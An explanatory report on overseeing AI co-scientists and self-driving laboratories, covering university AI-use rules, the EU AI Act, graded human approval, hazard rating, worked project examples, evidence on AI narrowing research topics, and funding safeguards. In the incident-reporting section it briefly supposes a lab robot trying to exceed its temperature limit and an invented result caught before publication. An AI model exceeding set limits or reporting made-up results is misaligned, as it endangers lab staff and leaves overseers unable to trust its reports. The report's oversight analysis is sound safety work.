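The clearest example is Melbourne Medical School's pilot of AI co-scientists, which set two conditions. Keenan explains that the three teams could use only publicly available datasets, so that no private information reached the AI platform, and that each team had a mentor to help define its research questions and interpret the results. Mentors are useful because people have most influence over a co-scientist's work before the run starts and after the results arrive. The data rule protects privacy but does not ensure accuracy, and the teams still found irrelevant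 references and overconfident conclusions. These conditions applied only to the pilot and were not university-wide policy. The school is now writing a practical guide and hopes to let researchers use private data under suitable controls.

The University of Arizona's guidelines don't mention agents, but they cover research projects from applying for money to sharing results. They advise scientists to keep "ALL chat logs or histories" with their other research records. A chat log may not be enough for an agent, because the visible conversation could consist of one request and one report, while the searches, discarded results and tool calls that produced the report sit in a separate log that the developer may delete. A university that wants equally complete records of agents' work should ask for the full run log and the model version.

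Arizona also recommends a disclosure scheme by the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini. Scientists would have to disclose AI use that helped them formulate questions or hypotheses, or design and conduct experiments. Disclosure would be optional for tasks such as finding references. The required disclosures cover a co-scientist's main functions, but Arizona offers the scheme only as a reference. It notes that ORI's advice is broader because it recommends identifying any generative AI tool used during the research.

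Universities sometimes state a funder's rules more strictly than the funder does. Arizona tells its scientists that they should explain their use of AI in NSF applications or risk an allegation of misconduct under the December 2025 changes. NSF's notice for applicants only encourages disclosure, and the December notice changed the definition of misconduct without mentioning disclosure. Following Arizona's version does little harm, but a university that punished someone for breaking it would have to rely on its own rules rather than NSF's.

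The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) enforces NIH's policy by requiring principal investigators to certify their applications during its internal submission process, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The signature gives the university a named person to question, but it is hard to certify that an idea is original when NIH hasn't explained how much an AI may contribute to it.

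### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI as a product and has two exemptions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. The second covers research, testing and development work on an AI system before it goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions.

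A co-scientist that a university builds only for its own laboratories should fall within the first exemption. Google's Co-Scientist is a harder case, because Google developed it for research but also offers it to businesses, and the Act doesn't explain how commercial use affects a system's "sole purpose". Gemini and Claude, the general-purpose models behind many co-scientists, clearly fall outside the exemption, since people also use them to write emails and software. The Act's preamble confirms that systems that don't meet the "sole purpose" test remain covered even when scientists use them for research.

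Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on their models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers have further duties for models that could pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 includes chemical and biological threats among the risks to assess. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

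These duties fall on the company that makes the model, not on the laboratory that asks it for a hypothesis. A laboratory that adapts a model can legally become a developer, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally requires using more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few universities could afford that for a leading model. Under the Act, a laboratory building its own co-scientist can ask the model's developer for information on what the model can do and where it fails.

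Losing the research exemption would usually make little difference to a laboratory. The Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or control critical infrastructure, and a system that only proposes hypotheses isn't one of them. Software that serves as a safety component of a laboratory robot, such as a program that stops its arm, might count as high-risk if the robot needs outside certification under EU machinery law. The program that chooses the robot's experiments could still face almost no rules.

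## How much human approval a project needs

The law mostly leaves laboratories and funders to decide when a person must approve what an AI co-scientist does. Too little approval lets dangerous or wasteful experiments go ahead, but if people have to approve too many steps, a robot that could work all night sits idle waiting for a reply.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Engineers call a person "in the loop" if the system must wait for that person's approval before each step. A person "on the loop" watches the system work and can stop it. In a third arrangement, a person reviews the record after the system finishes its task. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, arranges these on a scale. A person approves each step at level 1 and monitors continuously at level 2. At level 3 the system works alone within strict limits while someone stands by, and at level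 4 people check on it periodically.

Approval in advance can prevent a bad experiment, but the project has to wait for the approver. Having a person watch the experiment and stop it if necessary causes less delay, but it works only if the danger develops slowly enough for the person to react and if stopping makes the equipment safe. Stopping isn't always safe, since cutting the power to a reactor may also cut its cooling. Review afterwards can't undo an explosion, but it is usually enough for a literature search, because someone can correct a wrong summary before anyone acts on it.

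*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists human oversight and interruptibility as separate principles for managing AI agents. Laboratories should also check them separately, because a stop button gives little protection overnight if nobody who knows when to press it is there.

### What makes approval more than a signature

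King warns that putting a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. In his view, the approver needs "adequate information, time, authority and competence". Suppose a doctoral student receives a 40-page plan for a lab robot at five on a Friday, and her supervisor wants it running by six. She may understand the chemistry, but she lacks the time to read the plan properly and would find it hard to say no.

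Software can help give approvers the information they need. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey, a system that requires a person to approve a whole plan before any hardware moves. The plan lists the resources it needs, how its steps depend on one another, and a safety assessment with a stated level of confidence. The approver still needs some evidence from outside the system, because a wrong assumption in the plan may also make the safety assessment wrong. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend checking any high-consequence action against measurements that the agent doesn't control.

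A laboratory can check whether its approvers are reviewing requests by counting refusals. If someone has approved 500 requests in a row, either the system is very good or the person has stopped reading. Planting a few known errors in the requests would show whether the person is still reading them, and the laboratory can test its other checks the same way.

### The argument for graded oversight

Few people propose the same level of approval for every project. King wants it to depend on a system's demonstrated performance, the uncertainty, and whether an error would be serious or irreversible. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would match an agent's autonomy to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action. The reasoning behind such proposals runs roughly as follows:

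1. Projects differ in how much harm they could do and in how much autonomy the system has.
2. People can rate both the hazard and the autonomy before the work starts.
3. People who review the work can catch the errors that matter.
4. Approval should therefore become stricter as either the hazard or the autonomy rises.

A project's hazard and autonomy can change while it is under way. King points out that an apparently safe model can become dangerous when someone connects it to purchasing systems or laboratory equipment, and that a plan can combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence. A single rating at the start would miss both problems. The remedy is to rate kinds of action instead of whole projects, and to repeat the rating whenever the system gains a new tool.

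### Uncertain hazard ratings

A laboratory can rate a system's autonomy in advance fairly easily by counting the stages it may pass through alone, but rating hazard is much harder. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a general framework that covers fields such as finance and self-driving cars, bases the rating on how severe a failure would be, how likely it is and how easily people would detect it. At the highest risk the AI may only advise, and at medium risk a person must approve its output before it takes effect. But nobody knows how severe or likely a failure would be with a new molecule. The scientists who rate the hazard may also want to start work soon, which gives them a reason to rate it too low.

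It is reasonable to treat an uncertain hazard as a high one until a small, contained test shows otherwise. A chemist can make a few milligrams of an unfamiliar compound behind a shield before letting a robot make 50 grams. This rule has a real drawback, since it creates the most paperwork for the most original work, but in most chemistry and materials research one small test can remove much of that paperwork. The rule fails for organisms that can spread, because even a small sample could cause an outbreak. People outside the laboratory should rate the hazard of those organisms before any experiment.

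### Approval by habit

The third premise is the weakest. If an agent requests permission every two minutes during an eight-hour day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the approver will face 240 requests a day and see a dangerous one about once every four days. Few people could stay alert for that. In studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, which teaches people to ignore them. *Safe-SDL* makes the same point about operators who have to monitor too many streams of data.

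People may also be unable to catch an error however carefully they look. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, argues that autonomy is only as sound as the checking mechanism it depends on. Problems can go unseen in logs because nobody recorded an action or nobody looks. Automated judges can give confident but wrong verdicts. A highly autonomous system needs both a complete record and a reliable verdict, and the survey concludes that people should grant autonomy "only as far as the weaker mechanism still binds".

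Supporters of graded oversight can address the problem of habit by asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. A person who spends an hour on the limits of a week-long campaign will probably catch more than one who clicks "approve" 240 times a day. The second problem changes the argument's conclusion. If reviewers can't recognise a dangerous plan, adding more of them won't help, and the laboratory should restrict what the system can do. Physical interlocks, which cut the heat or lock a door whatever the software commands, protect people even when every reviewer has missed the danger. King wants interlocks that the planning software can't override.

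### Delay and competition

Even useful approval slows research. Suppose a robot can run two-hour experiments around the clock, completing 84 a week. If a person who works nine to five on weekdays must approve each one, the robot can start only about 25. The benefits of the research, such as a safer battery, also arrive later. King argues that requiring approval for every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable. Approving all 84 experiments together would remove most of the delay, which is a good reason to do so when the hazard is low and familiar.

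Competition is harder to deal with. A laboratory that waits for approval can lose a discovery to one that doesn't, and investors who have paid large sums will want results quickly. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars to build robotic "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round for automated materials research. Even a careful laboratory may start to rate its own hazards lower if its rivals do.

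Graded oversight reduces the pressure to skip approval because it barely slows low-hazard work, where most of the competition takes place. Funders, journals and insurers can set the same conditions for everyone they deal with, so that no laboratory is at a disadvantage for following the conditions. But a private company may not need a funder, journal or insurer. For the most hazardous work, only law can remove the advantage of skipping approval, and US law still leaves out much of the private sector.

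Approval should therefore become stricter as hazard or autonomy rises, but only where the approver has a realistic chance of spotting the danger. Where nobody has that chance, the system should have less freedom to act.

### An approved drug for a new disease

Suppose an AI co-scientist proposes testing an approved heart drug against a liver disease. Autonomy is low because the system only proposes the test, and hazard is low because the first experiment exposes liver cells in a dish to a drug that hospitals already stock. One scientist who knows the disease can choose the drugs, and nobody needs to watch the software search the literature. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes the published projects, which worked in much the same way.

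The hazard rises sharply when the project reaches patients. A drug is approved for particular doses and people, and a dose that is safe for an otherwise healthy heart patient may harm someone whose liver can't break the drug down. A clinical trial therefore needs approval from an ethics committee and usually from a regulator, whatever the laboratory decided about the work on cells.

Publication also needs care here, even though the laboratory hazard is low. The drug is already on sale, so a doctor who reads an exaggerated claim could prescribe it the next day without any trial. A clinician outside the project should check the paper and the press release before they go out.

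### A battery material from a self-driving laboratory

In the second project, a self-driving laboratory searches for a better battery material. The laboratory is highly autonomous, but the hazards are moderate and familiar, so approval works best at the start of the campaign. The laboratory's safety staff and a materials scientist should agree on the permitted ingredients, combinations, quantities and temperatures.

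*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a working system of this kind in chemistry. The equipment can run only after a researcher approves and enables a campaign. The agent interprets results and chooses the next measurements within the approved limits, but it can't change those limits or access the instrument directly. Laboratory software validates and logs each request. In a physical test that compared oxidants, the agent flagged failed sample transfers and identified the best oxidant and loading. An independent analysis of the data reproduced its ranking. The test shows that an agent can do useful work within such limits, but a single screening task gives little idea of how often the limits would stop a dangerous request.

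*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory relax its supervision once the system has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and would tighten it automatically after an incident. But after 300 operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1%, or nearly one incident a week at 84 experiments a week. That may be acceptable if an incident means a cracked crucible, but not if it means a fire. A good record with one family of materials is also weak evidence of safety with another, so the laboratory should return to the stricter rules when it introduces a new ingredient.

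The amount of human approval a project needs also depends on where it runs. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) accepts full autonomy as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment, but calls it an "unacceptable operational risk" at national facilities with many users, where failures are expensive and each user's experiment is different. A battery project might therefore run unattended overnight in its own laboratory but need an operator at a shared X-ray source.

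After the campaign, a specialist should examine a random sample of the products and every product the laboratory plans to report as new. The A-Lab dispute was about whether compounds had been identified correctly, which people could not have checked by watching the robots.

### A proposal involving a listed pathogen

In the third project, a scientist asks why a vaccine protects some people poorly, and one of the system's proposals involves a pathogen on an official list. The system has only written text, so its autonomy is low, but the hazard alone justifies the strictest approval. The laboratory should restrict access to the proposal and send it to the institution's review body, which can refuse it or require changes, and to any funder or regulator whose permission the law requires. The laboratory shouldn't itself approve the experiment.

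For high-risk work, King recommends institutional dual-use review, mandatory human authorisation, and restrictions on autonomous purchasing and synthesis. The AI system should therefore be unable to order materials or send commands to equipment for such projects. If the system suggests an improvement halfway through, the scientist should take the change back to the reviewers even if it looks minor, because they approved a particular plan. The logs also need protection because they may contain rejected ideas more dangerous than the one under review.

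Strict review delays some low-risk work with listed pathogens, such as testing a diagnostic kit on inactivated samples. A review body can shorten the wait by publishing which kinds of experiment it will decide quickly, but it shouldn't hand that decision to the laboratory.

| Project | Before work starts | While the system works | Afterwards | What needs a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drug, new disease | A scientist chooses which drugs to test in cells | Nobody needs to watch | An outside clinician checks the claims | Any move to animals or patients |
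| Battery material | Safety staff and a materials scientist approve limits for the campaign | Someone on call, and independent sensors, can stop the robots | A specialist checks a sample and every claimed discovery | A new ingredient, a larger batch or any incident |
| Listed pathogen | The institution's review body, and others where the law requires, approve the plan | People authorise each step | The review body examines the results | Any change to the plan |

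### The range of topics across a field

A laboratory can approve every step of its liver project without knowing that forty others have asked similar software the same question, so it is mainly up to funders to monitor the range of topics. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) see a need for laboratories to coordinate, both to reduce duplicated work and to keep projects diverse.

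The best-known evidence that AI narrows research is the 2026 *Nature* study by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of these, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The model scored 0.875 when checked against human experts, where 1 is perfect. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

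To measure the range of topics, the team used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The "knowledge extent" of a set of papers is the distance from its centre to its most distant member:

KE = max ‖p_i − c‖

where p_i is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the set. For each field, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, compared their knowledge extents and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The contraction appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results.

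The most likely cause they found was the availability of data. Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no relationship with AI use.

The 4.63% is a distance in a model's map of science, so it doesn't mean that scientists study 4.63% fewer topics. The measure depends on the single most distant paper, so a few unusual papers can affect it. However, a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics, gave a similar result. The study also compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have become narrower only if they had displaced a lot of other work. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, that they miss AI use which authors don't mention, and that their results for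 the period since ChatGPT are preliminary.

### Other evidence on narrowing

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) examined work published between 2004 and 2024 and found that, in most fields, the five most common topics made up a larger share of AI-based work than of other work, by about 20 percentage points. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on measures of novelty, though this depended on how scientists used AI. These findings can both be true, because papers on the same few topics can each contain something new.

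*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing co-scientists. Tang and Yang gave sets of five related papers to five idea-generating systems, including one modelled on Co-Scientist, and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. The average distance between ideas in the same area was 7.5% smaller than the distance between human papers in that area, and about 6% smaller for the Co-Scientist design. Switching models helped little, since ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers were.

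The test probably exaggerates the gap, because an idea that combines five papers will tend to lie somewhere between them, while the human papers in the comparison had no such starting point. Four of the five language models were also small ones that anyone can download. But the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the largest gap, about 11%, so the results don't suggest that a more capable model solves the problem.

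So far, any narrowing of research topics is hard to see in science as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the team removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions, because much of the similarity had come from journals' formatting. The study includes papers whether or not their authors used AI, so it could easily miss a change confined to a small share of them. It also ends before co-scientists were in wide use.

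AI can even widen the range of topics researchers study. In July 2021 scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. It found no similar shift in early drug development. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, which fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI research moves toward topics with available data. Funders have good reason to monitor the range of topics, but the evidence is too mixed to justify limiting how many projects may use a co-scientist.

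### Staged grants

A staged grant releases money in parts as a project meets agreed conditions. It might, for example, pay for source checks before experiments. NIH already offers phased awards in which the second part depends on milestones, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe the National Science Foundation's X-Labs programme as milestone-funded. For work led by an AI co-scientist, the funder could hold back the main payment until an outside scientist has confirmed the result of one small experiment and the laboratory has shown its logs. This would let the funder refuse to pay after making the award but before the expensive work begins.

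Funding projects in stages could save a lot of money. Suppose a funder supports 100 proposals at £500,000 each, or £50 million in total. If it paid £50,000 for each first stage and continued with a quarter of the projects, it would spend £16.25 million and could use the rest to test other ideas. But some of the 75 stopped projects would have succeeded, and laboratories would struggle to keep staff while waiting for a decision.

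Badly chosen milestones could also narrow research further. If only positive results release the next payment, applicants will propose experiments that are likely to succeed and interpret doubtful results generously. It would be better to release the payment for any clear result, positive or negative. Staged funding suits costly projects that have an informative early test, but it works poorly for open-ended research because nobody can say in advance what the milestone should be.

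### Incident reporting

King includes incident reporting among the safeguards for institutions that deploy advanced AI scientists. Useful reports would cover near misses as well as injuries, such as a robot that tried to exceed its temperature limit or an invented result that someone caught just before publication. Laboratories would learn from one another's mistakes, and the people who rate hazards would have some data instead of guesses. Funders would also need to know how many experiments each laboratory ran, since ten incidents in 100 runs is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000.

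The main difficulty is getting people to report failures. Under *Safe-SDL*'s rule, a laboratory with a clean record gains more autonomy, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about a small failure. US aviation has a partial solution. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A research funder could similarly promise not to cut a grant because of a promptly reported near miss, and penalise concealment instead. It should keep the details of any dual-use incident confidential and publish only the general lesson.

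### Money for unfashionable questions

King proposes "virtual research councils", AI systems that would divide laboratory time and computing among competing projects within objectives set by people. The councils would reserve some resources for speculative research, replication, basic measurement and neglected problems. Tomašev and colleagues favour markets in which people and AI agents trade scarce resources, though they accept that not every outcome has an economic value. A market could reduce duplicated experiments, but research on a disease that affects mainly poor people would attract few bids, so public money would still have to pay for it.

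A funder could set aside part of a programme, perhaps 5%, for questions that few groups study, and it wouldn't need an AI council to do so. The hard part is deciding what qualifies, because applicants will describe popular work as neglected, reviewers tend to trust what they know, and some questions are unpopular for good reasons. New Zealand's Health Research Council has partly addressed this in its Explorer Grants by checking proposals against basic criteria and then choosing by lottery among those that pass. The lottery keeps the panel's preferences out of the final choice, but it doesn't ensure that people apply with unusual ideas.

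Some of the reserved money should therefore pay for data. If scientists use AI mainly where data already exist, a grant to measure a neglected parasite's proteins or test an overlooked class of battery materials could attract other laboratories without anyone telling them what to study. AlphaFold's effect on basic research suggests that this can work, but drug development has not shifted in a similar way, so data alone may not be enough for research on a neglected subject to lead to a treatment.
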